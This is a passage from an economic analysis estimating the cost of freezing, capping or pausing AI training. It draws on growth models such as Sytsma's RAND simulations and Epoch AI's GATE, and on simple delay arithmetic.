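Spending is even more uneven than use. PYMNTS cites an index from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, in which the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI developers' business revenue. The other 99% could presumably do much more with the current models. But the few heavy users may be the customers who would pay for better models, so a freeze could hurt developers' revenue more than it hurts the typical firm.

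The history of earlier technologies also gives reason to doubt that adoption alone would be enough. Carollo and colleagues describe AI as a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity for many years. Such technologies spread widely, prompt related inventions and keep improving. A freeze would still allow AI to spread and prompt related inventions, but it would prevent most of the improvement in the core technology.

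### Estimating training dependence

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues allow a rough estimate if we suppose that a freeze holds AI's reach at the 14% of work they estimated for mid-2026, while people adopt AI as quickly as each scenario assumes.

| Scenario for 2030 | Work done with AI, no freeze | Work done with AI, frozen models | Share of the TFP gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 2.8% | 30% |
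| Substantial | 12% | 5.6% | 53–68% |
| Extreme | 30% | 8.4% | 72–89% |

The lower percentages assume that better software around the frozen models raises the gain on each task as much as new models would have. The higher percentages assume that the gain per task stays at 35%, as in the modest scenario. The estimate may be too high, because better software would also widen the range of tasks the frozen models can do, and models released since mid-2026 can do more. It may be too low if people would lose interest in AI that had stopped improving.

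The survey by Karger and colleagues gives similar figures for the 2040s by a different method. Its "slow" case describes AI that can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. The case also includes some household robots, but the rest is close to what existing models can do. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist expects growth of 2% a year by 2050 in the slow case, 2.5% on the path economists think likely and 3.5% with rapid progress.

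Two official forecasts for the same period, of 1.3% and 1.6% growth, can serve as baselines for an economy with little help from AI. Relative to these, AI adds 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points of growth on the expected path, and 0.5 points of that would disappear in the slow case. Training dependence, the share of the gain that needs new training, is therefore 42% to 56%. The same calculation for the rapid case gives 68% to 79%. These economists may have assumed that AI would keep improving after 2030 even in the slow case, so a freeze lasting until 2050 would probably cost more than these figures imply.

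### Moving compute from training to customers

A halt to training would free a large number of chips. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI compute in the United States rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. Data on how companies divide this spending are very scarce, so Korinek and McKelvey rely on anecdotal accounts and assume that half goes to inference and half to training and research.

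If that is right, companies that stopped all training could double the compute they devote to customers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has suggested a milder rule, under which companies would spend 80% of their compute on customers and 20% on research and development, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Starting from an equal split, this would raise the compute devoted to customers by 60%.

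A doubling is less impressive than it sounds because it happens only once. American AI compute roughly tripled every year in 2024 and 2025, so it doubled about every seven months anyway. By Korinek and McKelvey's measure, which also counts the rising quality of what each chip produces, inference output grew 39-fold a year, doubling about every ten weeks.

We can also put a rough limit on what the freed chips are worth. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI services brought in $164 billion in 2025. Customers buy the most valuable services first, so a second batch of the same size would be worth less, unless companies had been turning buyers away. The extra inference would therefore have been worth at most about $164 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. That would offset all of a small gross loss but only a small part of a loss of several trillion dollars.

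The benefit also shrinks as inference gets cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of inference at a fixed level of quality falls by 94% a year, to about a sixteenth. A firm wouldn't use AI today for a task that needs $16 of inference and saves $10, though the extra capacity from a freeze might lower the price enough to make it worthwhile. If prices keep falling at the estimated rate, in a year the task will cost about $1 even without the freed chips. The freed chips would then only make room for tasks that need as much inference but save less than $1.

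However, a strict freeze would slow the fall in prices. Korinek and McKelvey's price index follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, and much of the decline seems to come from newly trained small models that match older, larger ones. Cheaper hardware contributes far less. Their figures imply that each year a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, although caching and better software would add to that. A ban on all training would therefore keep inference relatively expensive, and the chips freed from training would stay valuable for longer. A cap on only the largest runs would preserve more of the fall in prices.

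Engineers, like chips, could move to other work. IFP suggests they might work on new applications or on specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An estimate that lowers training dependence to account for what these chips and engineers produce would count that output twice if it also subtracted it when calculating the net cost.

### Would frozen models still transform the economy?

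In an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that even if AI progress stopped completely that day, the next twenty years would bring a change comparable to the internet, as people found new uses for existing models and built software and businesses around them.

"Comparable to the internet" is a large claim by ordinary standards. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the information technology boom of the late 1990s added 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Ten years at that rate would raise TFP by nearly 7%. The mid-2026 models would fall somewhat short of this on their own. They had raised TFP by perhaps 0.25% to 0.4% at a tenth of their potential use, so full use would raise it by 2.5% to 4%. The rest would have to come from new software and business models, which is plausible over twenty years.

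But 7% is much smaller than the growth that Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect from better models. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Under this "Plan A", developers keep training better models until the mid-2030s, when AI matches the top human experts in essentially every profession, and then stop for several years. The economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Governments later limit growth to about one doubling a year, and by 2036 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

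Most of this growth comes from making more copies of the AI. If an AI can do everything a human expert can, each new chip adds a worker, and each new robot adds one that can do physical work. Kokotajlo expects this artificial workforce to double once or twice a year. The artificial workforce makes little difference to the economy at first, but once it outnumbers human workers, output grows at nearly the same rate as it does.

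If this is right, the share of the gain that needs new training depends heavily on when the freeze starts. A freeze in 2026 would prevent almost all of the growth in the scenario, while one that began after AI had reached the level of top experts would prevent much less, because companies could keep running more copies of the models they already had. The 85% growth figure is best read as an illustration, since the AI Futures Project offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. That growth also requires AI and robots that can replace people in nearly every job.

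Peter McCluskey, an investor, is more optimistic than Kokotajlo about what frozen models could do. In an online exchange with the researcher Matthew Barnett, McCluskey predicted that growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if the basic intelligence of AI stopped improving in 2027, as people adapted AI to robotics and other uses. He also doubted that any proposed pause would stop progress completely.

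Barnett argued that the cost of a pause grows as AI takes over more of the economy. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates at least tenfold. AI would then drive nearly all innovation and improvement in living standards, so stopping it would amount to stopping technological progress in general. Barnett compared a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880.

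Much of the exchange was about robots. McCluskey argued that current AI is already intelligent enough for a good deal of manual work, and that the remaining problems are ordinary engineering ones, such as choosing which designs to mass-produce and training robots for particular jobs. While AI is improving quickly, robot makers have a reason to wait for the next generation before choosing a design. A pause would remove that reason. McCluskey expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027.

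Barnett was confident that this would not happen with or without a pause, at least if it meant robots fully taking over 10% of the physical tasks that Americans did by hand at the start of 2026. Barnett also thought a pause would slow robotics directly, because most advocates want to limit the supply of AI chips, which robot developers need too. Robotics lacks data more than computing power, but one of the main ways to get data is to simulate robots, which takes a lot of computing.

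Barnett's point about chips applies to the proposal to make only inference chips, and a moratorium on data centres could have a similar effect. But a halt or cap on only the largest general-purpose models could leave robot developers with more chips than before, because the big AI companies would need fewer for training.

McCluskey's growth forecast looks too high for the years up to 2030. If firms made full use of the mid-2026 models by then, GDP would be about 4% to 6% higher, including the effect of extra investment. Spread over four years, that gain adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. If half of all work is manual, robots take over a tenth of that manual work, and the displaced workers find equally productive jobs, output would rise by roughly another 5%, or a little over one point a year. With ordinary growth of 2%, total annual growth would be between 4% and 5% under these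 generous assumptions. Growth above 5% is possible later, because models from 2027 would be more capable and robots could keep spreading after 2030.

Barnett's conclusion, however, depends on AI that can replace people in most kinds of work. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in the GATE model, growth in world output reaches about 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive only around full automation. Even 12% would be about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

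The comparison with electricity is less convincing. A pause on electricity in 1880 would have come when factories had almost no electric motors. According to Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, American manufacturers began to switch to electric power in the 1890s, did not use more of it than steam power until about 1920, and completed the change in the 1940s. A freeze on AI training is more like a ban on designing better motors while factories continue to install existing ones. Such a ban would have cost almost all the gain from electrification in 1880, but much less by 1920. The closer AI in 2026 is to electricity in 1880 rather than 1920, the larger its training dependence.

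McCluskey and Barnett could both be right about growth. If the economy grew by 5% a year with frozen models and by 20% with new ones, existing AI would more than double the usual growth rate, as McCluskey expects, but the freeze would still lower annual growth by 15 percentage points. The cost of a freeze depends on how much better the blocked models would have been, so evidence that existing models are very useful does not by itself show that the cost would be low.

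### Longer freezes

The share of the gain that needs new training rises with the length of a freeze, because the gains from existing models eventually run out. Guthmann's question about one year, five years and longer therefore has a different answer for each period.

In an invented example, existing models would raise GDP by 5% if everyone made full use of them, and firms achieve a fifth of the remaining gain each year. Without a freeze, a new generation of models arrives at the start of each year from the second onwards. Each generation could add another 2% to GDP, and firms adopt it at the same speed.

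| Year of the freeze | Gain from existing models | Further gain if training continues | Training dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 49% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 11.1% | 71% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 30.1% | 86% |

A pause in training costs nothing in the first year, because firms are still putting existing models to use. By the tenth year, those models have delivered most of the gains they can, while the gains from new models would still be growing. Multiplying the cost of a one-year pause by ten therefore gives far too low an estimate for a ten-year pause.

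Slow adoption lowers the cost of a freeze mainly because it makes the baseline smaller. If firms in the example achieved only a tenth of the missing gain each year, the loss in the fifth year would fall from 3.3% of GDP to 1.8%. Training dependence would hardly change, at 47%, because slow firms would be just as slow to adopt the new models.

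## Growth models that compare a restricted and an unrestricted economy

An economy that produces less this year also invests less, so it has fewer machines and chips next year. If AI does research, the economy also has fewer new ideas. Multiplying a baseline by the share of the gain that a restriction removes leaves out these knock-on losses. Growth models include them by simulating the economy year by year, once with the restriction and once without it.

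*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, compares two simulated economies. AI only assists people in "Tool World", while in "Agent World" it also does jobs on its own, including research. Epoch AI's GATE model is better suited to representing a limit on training because it models in more detail how compute becomes capable AI.

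### Sytsma's equations

In both worlds, output depends on capital, technology and labour:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

Y is GDP, K is capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI workers, and ω is how many people's work each one can do, from 1 to 10. If AI workers double the total workforce, output rises by 57% at first (2^0.65 = 1.57). It eventually reaches twice its original level as investors add buildings and machines to match.

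The supply of AI workers depends on compute, C, which the economy buys with a fixed share of its GDP:

yearly change in C = (share of GDP spent on compute × Y) ÷ price of compute − depreciation of C

N = χ × C

The price of compute falls by 15% a year. The main unknown is χ, the number of AI workers that one petaFLOP-day of compute (about 8.6 × 10^19 operations) supports. Sytsma's range runs from one worker per 100 petaFLOP-days to one per 100,000. The favourable end, 100 petaFLOP-days per worker, is close to what a human brain would use in a working year if it performs 10^15 operations a second.

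Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts the capacity of a dollar's worth of hardware at about 10^18 operations a year. If Sytsma's range refers to a year of work, the chips for one AI worker would cost between $8,600 and $8.6 million. Spending 1% of US GDP on chips would therefore buy enough for anywhere from 36,000 to 36 million AI workers.

In Sytsma's model, AI workers also begin to help create more AI workers in some year between 2026 and 2030. Sytsma represents this "takeoff" by letting χ rise as compute gets cheaper. By 2045, compute would cost 96% less than in 2025, and χ would be 1.4 to 26 times its starting value.

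The last equation describes how research produces new technology:

yearly change in A = λ × R × A^φ

R is research effort, and λ is a constant set so that productivity grows by 0.9% in the first year. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI researchers add to the human ones, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people.

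### Results of the 1,000 simulations

Sytsma simulated the restricted and unrestricted economies from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, each time with a different random combination of values for the uncertain parameters. Both economies start with the same GDP, capital, population and technology.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
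| Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Mean GDP in 2045, relative to Tool World | | 1.00 | 3.55 |

Agent World grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, with a median gap of 2.6 points. The mean is higher because a few runs grow extremely fast, in some cases more than 10 points a year faster than Tool World, while no run grows much slower than Tool World.

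Compounding widens the difference between the mean and the median. With the median gap of 2.6 points, Agent World's GDP in 2045 is about 1.65 times Tool World's, less than half the headline ratio of about 3.6. If the economy starts at $31 trillion, output in the two worlds would differ in 2045 by about $30 trillion in a typical run and nearly $120 trillion on average. Both numbers are correct, but readers who see only "3.6 times larger" will probably take it for the typical result.

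Sytsma also reports that Agent World's GDP is several orders of magnitude larger in some runs. If that means at least a thousand times larger, an average of 3.55 allows at most two such runs out of 1,000. Those two would account for most of the gap between the average and 1.65.

Agent World's output pulls ahead only after some time, in most runs within 10 to 15 years, as compute gets cheaper and AI workers multiply. A ban on AI agents that ended in 2030 would therefore reduce output only slightly while it lasted, although it might delay the later growth.

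In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster than Agent World, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to the agents in these runs being few and not much more productive than people. Another reason may be that the model's equations give human researchers a boost from AI tools only in Tool World, so Agent World can end up with less research when it has few agents. In practice, researchers in Agent World could use the tools too.

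### Which parameters matter most

To find out which parameters drive the gap, Sytsma trained a random forest, a type of statistical model, to predict each run's result from its parameters. Sytsma then shuffled one parameter's values at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling χ, the number of AI workers per unit of compute, worsened the predictions most. The share of GDP spent on compute and the productivity of AI researchers also mattered a good deal, and the other parameters mattered much less.

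There is no direct evidence for the value of χ, and Sytsma puts it in a group labelled "highly speculative". The results depend on how the random draws are spread across its range, which Sytsma does not specify. AI workers' chips cost less than about $86,000 each in nine runs out of ten if the draws are spread evenly, but in only a third of runs if each tenfold step in the range gets an equal number of draws.

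Assumed spending on compute ranges from 0.3% to 10% of GDP. If the values are spread evenly, they average about 5%, or $1.6 trillion a year in an economy of 2025's size. That is seven times what Korinek and McKelvey estimate the United States spent on AI compute in 2025. Some of the average GDP gap between the restricted and unrestricted economies therefore comes from assuming very high spending on compute. GDP also counts that spending as output, so the gap in consumption is smaller than the gap in GDP.

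Sytsma also finds an apparent threshold. Growth improves only slightly in economies where AI makes up less than a quarter of researchers, but dramatically where it makes up at least 90%. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. However, much of this pattern comes from measuring AI by its share. AI doubles the number of researchers when it makes up half of them, but multiplies the number by ten at 90% and by a hundred at 99%. Policymakers also don't choose the share in the model. It is high in runs where AI workers are cheap, and those runs grow fast anyway.

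### Tool World is a poor stand-in for a training limit

Tool World lets developers train models of any size but allows those models only to assist people. Most proposals to restrict training would not limit what AI may do. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, or the similar regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), companies could keep replacing workers with any agents they already had.

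In Sytsma's model, a limit on training would hold down each AI worker's abilities while the number of AI workers kept growing with the supply of chips. The economy would then end up between the two worlds, and how close it came to Agent World would depend on how well existing agents can replace people. Sytsma thinks existing systems may be less productive than an average worker, which would put them below the bottom of the range for ω.

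The way Sytsma models tools widens the gap further. The production function for Tool World contains only human workers, and AI helps them only by speeding up research. The model therefore omits the direct gain in output when a programmer or call-centre worker gets more done with AI, which is the kind of gain that almost all the estimates in the middle of the baseline range measure. As a result, AI raises Tool World's GDP by only 3% in twenty years, while Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise productivity by 15% in about ten. If Tool World's output were 15% higher, the average ratio in 2045 would fall from 3.6 to 3.1, and the typical ratio from 1.65 to 1.44.

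Agent World relies on several generous assumptions. One is that AI workers can replace people in every task, which leaves no human-only work to slow growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but growth is still limited because people improve slowly at the remaining tasks. Sytsma acknowledges that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if AI and people needed each other.

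The model also assumes a frictionless transition, in which displaced workers move to other useful work or enjoy their leisure, and neither energy shortages nor political opposition interferes. However, Sytsma (2025) suggests in a primer, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, that AI's economic effects may be slow to arrive. Agents in the model are also safe, so catastrophe never reduces output.

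Some modeling choices make the gap smaller. The simulations end in 2045, when Agent World is growing fastest. Compute gets only 15% cheaper each year, although one study Sytsma cites implies that computing per dollar grows about 32% a year. Better software lowers the cost of an AI worker only through the takeoff mechanism. The 3.8-point gap is best read as a rough estimate of what an economy would lose by banning autonomous AI workers altogether, if such workers are safe and able to do any job.

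### Where the text, tables and equations disagree

Several values in the report differ from one place to another.

| Quantity | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation of compute | 10% in the description of the model | 15% in the parameter table and appendix |
| People whose research one AI researcher can do | 1 to 10 in the description of the model | 1 to 20 in the parameter table and appendix |
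| Increase in χ when compute gets ten times cheaper, with the strongest takeoff effect | Twofold in the text | Tenfold in the equation |
| Extra growth in 2045 if AI makes up at least 90% of researchers | Over 15 points in the introduction | At least 25 points in the key findings, over 30 in the results |

The simulations probably used the values in the parameter table, because Sytsma later mentions 20 as one of the high values for research productivity. The depreciation rate matters little, since raising it from 10% to 15% would leave the economy with around 15% fewer AI workers, while χ varies a thousandfold. The range for research productivity matters more, because that parameter is one of the three most influential and the midpoint of its range is almost twice as high in the table as in the text.

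The equation for new ideas has a confusing sign. Sytsma sets φ at 0.45 and explains that a positive value makes ideas harder to find. In the equation as printed, a positive φ means that people discover more each year as their knowledge grows. The growth rate of knowledge still falls, but only because the yearly additions grow more slowly than the total. Sytsma's explanation fits a different equation, like the one that Epoch AI uses for progress in chips and software:

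growth rate of A = λ × R × A^(−φ)

The difference is small for the main results. When knowledge doubles, the same research effort produces 32% less growth under the printed equation and 27% less under this one. Under either version, a lasting 1% increase in research eventually raises the level of technology by about 2%. The same increase raises the stock of ideas by only 0.35% in the model by Korinek and colleagues, so Sytsma's results depend on a much more optimistic assumption about what extra research can achieve.

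The sign does reverse the meaning of another parameter, φ. Sytsma lets φ rise or fall by up to 0.03 as AI takes over research and describes a rise as a new bottleneck, but in the printed equation a rise makes discovery faster. A change of 0.01 can shift the growth gap by one to three percentage points, so the confusion could matter a great deal to anyone who adjusts φ. It should affect the averages much less, because the range is symmetrical around zero.

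### The cost of going without agents

Sytsma also calculates how large Tool World's other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. Sytsma adds up each run's output to 2045, discounted at 8% a year, and then finds each world's "certainty equivalent", the guaranteed amount a planner would value as highly as the uncertain results of the 1,000 runs. The required benefit is the percentage by which Tool World's output would have to rise for the two worlds to have the same certainty equivalent.

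| Planner's aversion to risk | Required benefit, as a multiple of 2025 GDP | In dollars, with a GDP of $31 trillion | As a rise in Tool World's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (low) | 2.8 | $87 trillion | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 | $78 trillion | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 | $68 trillion | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 | $53 trillion | 14% |
| 10 (high) | 1.2 | $37 trillion | 10% |

The multiples of GDP are totals for the whole period. Tool World's discounted output to 2045 is about twelve years' worth of 2025 GDP, and 10% of that is 1.2 years' worth. For the most cautious planner, Sytsma gives $32 trillion instead of $37 trillion, which implies a smaller GDP. In yearly terms, safety and other benefits would have to be worth 10% to 23% of Tool World's output every year for two decades.

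Agent World gets most of its advantage late in the period, and at a discount rate of 8% a year, a dollar of output in 2045 is worth only 21 cents today. This is why these percentages may seem low for an economy that ends up 3.6 times larger on average. When Sytsma assumes that the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. The choice of end date therefore affects the estimate about as much as the planner's attitude to risk does.

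A more risk-averse planner needs less compensation for giving up agents, because risk aversion gives more weight to the runs in which agents achieve little. The calculation includes only the risk that AI workers might prove expensive or unproductive. The printed formula divides Tool World's value by Agent World's, which would make the required benefit negative, so the percentages make sense only if the ratio is inverted.

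### The value of an earlier start

Sytsma also estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by a year is worth about 60% of GDP. To get this figure, Sytsma shifts the path of output in Agent World one year earlier, from just before the takeoff onward. The gain in each year is then the next year's output minus that year's output, discounted to the present.

This method counts ordinary growth as a benefit of AI. Moving any growing economy forward by a year makes it richer in every year, even if it has no AI. The last column below applies Sytsma's formula to an economy that simply grows by 2% a year, with a "takeoff" in 2028.

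| Discount rate | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Economy with 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.27 |
| 8% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| 12% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.15 |

All values are multiples of 2025 GDP. The lowest estimates are close to the values for an economy that just keeps growing at 2%. Without ordinary growth, the median at a discount rate of 8% falls from about 0.6 to 0.4 times GDP, or from $19 trillion to $12 trillion.

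Even the lower figure is probably too high. Moving the whole path forward a year gives the economy the following year's chips, technology and population, whereas an earlier takeoff would change only when AI workers begin to multiply themselves. The takeoff year varied by up to four years between runs, yet it was not among the parameters that most affected growth. If a single year were worth 60% of GDP, the takeoff year should have had a larger effect.

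Sytsma then divides the 60% by twelve to get 5% of GDP for each month of delay, and compares that with the 1.2 years of GDP in the previous table. Sytsma concludes that Tool World becomes the better choice if safety measures delay agents by more than about 24 months. Taken literally, the comparison implies that a two-year delay would cost as much as having no agents until 2045. It is flawed because it sets the figure for a very cautious planner against a median that ignores risk and includes ordinary growth.

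### How GATE connects compute to output

GATE models the world economy as a loop in which investment increases the supply of compute, more compute allows AI to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

The first part of the model tracks "effective compute", which is the number of operations all chips can perform multiplied by software efficiency. If better methods let developers train an equally good model with half as many operations, effective compute doubles. Research spending improves both chips and software, but with diminishing returns. By default, software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year and computing per dollar by 27.5%. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware affects only new chips. Chips wear out at 30% a year, and expanding their supply quickly is very expensive.

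The second part divides effective compute between training and inference. Larger training runs raise the share of tasks that AI can do, and inference determines how many "digital workers" are available for each of those tasks. Developers can make up for a smaller training run by using more inference on each task. In the default settings, a hundredfold increase in inference on a task is as good as a tenfold increase in training, up to 100,000 times as much inference.

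The third part turns work into output. Digital workers can fully replace people in automated tasks, as they can in Agent World, but the economy still needs the other tasks. Epoch AI combines the tasks in a formula that keeps output low when any of them is in short supply:

T = (average of Tᵢ^−0.65 over all tasks)^(−1/0.65)

Y = K^0.35 × T^0.65

Tᵢ is the amount of work that people and digital workers do on task i, and T is the combined result. If AI does half the tasks in unlimited quantities, T can rise at most about sixfold, even if all the displaced workers move to the other half. In Agent World, unlimited AI workers would mean unlimited output.

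Finally, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, buildings, chips and research, and decides how to divide the compute. The planner makes both choices to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task, and invests accordingly. Epoch AI reports that world growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%, and that the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Actual AI spending was around $200 billion in 2024. The hosts of a critical podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, point out that world output grows by 23% in 2027 in the default scenario.

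Epoch AI warns against treating these results as precise predictions. The model assumes that software can do physical work without robots, which overstates growth. It also leaves out all technological progress outside AI, which understates it. One optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much AI will be able to automate, another cuts the returns to research, and a third stops workers from changing tasks. Epoch AI's figure of 12% growth at 40% automation comes from a run with all three switched on.

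### How a training limit would enter GATE

Epoch AI suggests that users could explore the effects of regulation by capping large training runs. The cap would apply to the variable that determines which tasks AI can do:

largest training run, in effective compute ≤ cap × software efficiency

The model's default settings show roughly what such a cap would do. The model assumes that AI starts out able to do about 10% of tasks. Further automation begins when the largest training run, adjusted for the help that extra inference can give, reaches about 10^30.6 effective operations. Each tenfold increase after that automates about another 15% of all tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5. Software can become at most 10,000 times more efficient, and extra inference can do the work of a training run about 300 times larger.

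The table below shows how far automation could go under three caps, given these settings. The last two columns give the highest possible output relative to an economy without AI, assuming unlimited inference chips but no additional buildings or machines.

| Cap on each training run | Tasks AI could eventually do | Highest output if displaced workers change tasks | Highest output if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
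| 10^24 operations | 10% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 10^26 operations | 39% | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10^28 operations | 70% | 7.2 times | 3.3 times |
| No cap | 100% | No limit | No limit |

The strictest cap in the table, proposed by Scher and colleagues, is a fiftieth of the size of the largest training run at the start of 2025, so in GATE the share of automated tasks would never rise. A cap a hundred times higher would let AI automate almost 40% of tasks. These percentages depend on settings that Epoch AI considers highly uncertain, especially the compute needed to automate all tasks, which could plausibly be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. Unlike in Sytsma's model, a permanent training limit in GATE leads to a maximum level of output, no matter how many chips the economy builds.

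The economy might take a very long time to reach that maximum, because a task at the limit of what AI could do would need 100,000 times as much inference as it would with a model trained for it. Growth in buildings and machines would raise the maximum.

The calculation also assumes that software keeps improving. In GATE, that progress depends on research spending, so a cap on training would not directly slow it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lends this some support. It checked how many past innovations developers could have made under various caps, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. A treaty that also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would keep automation further below the percentages in the table.

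Some software advances make AI cheaper at tasks it can already do, and others let it do new ones, but a single number for all software progress combines the two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises earlier models of AI progress for missing this difference by treating research as a single quantity, and Epoch AI lists a similar problem among GATE's limitations. A cap on training would probably block more of the new abilities than of the savings, so the table may overstate what software could achieve under a cap.

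A cap would also change how the planner invests. Most early AI spending in GATE is meant to prepare for full automation, so a permanent cap would remove much of the reason for it. People could then consume more in the first years than without the cap, and the loss would come later. Sytsma's model can't produce this pattern because it fixes in advance the share of GDP that goes into compute.

If the cap were temporary, the supply of chips could keep growing while it lasted, and developers could start much larger training runs as soon as it ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this effect for a single AI company. After a pause, the company has more compute than when it stopped, so once it resumes, it needs less time to reach the next milestones than it would have needed without a pause. A one-year pause would therefore delay later models by less than a year, unless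 the prospect of the pause had discouraged companies from buying chips.

Epoch AI's paper and its announcement of the model report no results from runs with a capped training size, and the documentation does not list a cap among the settings that users can adjust. The closest option is to set a maximum share of tasks that AI can ever do, such as 80%. That could represent a permanent limit on training but not a temporary one, and users would have to work out themselves which share corresponds to a given cap.

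## How a delay becomes a sum of money

Most public claims about the cost of a pause rest on simple arithmetic that uses only the length of the delay, the size of the gain and the size of the economy. Growth models such as GATE, by contrast, need a computer and dozens of settings.

### The delay formula

Suppose AI would raise output by a share of GDP, S(t), that climbs over the years until it reaches a plateau, S. A restriction postpones the whole climb by d years, so output in year t is higher by only S(t − d). If Y is annual GDP without AI, the loss is

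loss = sum over all years of Y × [S(t) − S(t − d)]

If Y stays constant and a dollar lost in 2040 counts as much as a dollar lost today, the sum is simply

loss = d × S × Y

The speed and shape of the climb do not affect the total loss. The delay shifts the curve d years to the right, so every level of gain, from zero up to the plateau S, arrives d years late. The gap between the two curves is therefore d years wide at every height, and its area is d × S.

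With GDP at $31 trillion, a one-year delay costs about $220 billion if the gain from AI levels off at 0.7% of GDP, which is Acemoglu's estimate of the ten-year productivity gain, and $1.55 trillion if it levels off at 5%. The $1.55 trillion total is the same whether the 5% would have arrived evenly over ten years or all at once. In the first case, the delay lowers output by $155 billion a year for about ten years. In the second, the economy loses the full 5% for one year.

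S should include only the part of the gain that needs new training. If that part is half of the 5%, the loss is $775 billion. The variable d is the delay in the gain, which can differ from the length of the restriction. A one-year halt to training delays the gain by less than a year if developers catch up afterwards, and by more than a year if research teams break up in the meantime.

Discounting makes later losses count for less, while growth in the rest of the economy makes them larger, because 5% of a bigger GDP is more money. Only the difference between the two rates matters. If ρ is the discount rate minus the growth rate, and the gain climbs evenly over T years, the loss in today's money is

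loss = d × S × Y × f(d) × f(T), where f(x) = (1 − e^(−ρx)) ÷ (ρx)

For the 5% gain that arrives over ten years, a discount rate of 5% with no growth reduces the loss from $1.55 trillion to $1.19 trillion. Adding 2% growth raises it to $1.32 trillion. The speed at which the gain arrives now matters a little, because at the same discount and growth rates the loss would be $1.15 trillion if the gain took twenty years. These corrections are small because the shortfall disappears once the delayed economy also reaches the full gain.

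### Catch-up, permanent lag and slower growth

If AI keeps raising output with no foreseeable plateau, the cost of a restriction depends mostly on what happens after it ends. In a hypothetical economy, new models would add 1% of today's GDP to output each year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. A two-year government halt to this progress would leave output lower by 2% of today's GDP than it would have been. The table shows three ways output could change after the halt ends.

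| After the two-year halt | Shortfall in year 20 | Loss over 20 years | Loss over 50 years | Present value at 5%, no end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full catch-up within another two years | None | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Progress resumes at the old rate, two years behind for good | 2.0% of GDP | $11.8 trillion | $30.4 trillion | $11.8 trillion |
| Progress resumes 10% slower than before | 3.8% of GDP | $16.8 trillion | $66.1 trillion | $23.0 trillion |

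The restriction is the same in all three rows, but the cost over fifty years varies by a factor of more than fifty, depending on what is assumed to happen afterward.

Developers can fully catch up after a halt only if something accumulates during it, such as chips or better algorithms. People who write about AI call this stored-up potential an overhang. The forum post *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities and expects something in between. Developers could return to the curve they would have followed without the pause, or they could resume at the old speed and stay behind by the length of the pause. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one, and better AI helps them produce better AI. A pause interrupts both processes, which makes full catch-up unlikely.

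A commenter on the post suggested that the opposite might happen. Developers short of compute might look harder for fundamentally more efficient methods, and so be further ahead once they get more. The post's author doubted this, since developers already have every reason to look for such methods. There is little evidence either way.

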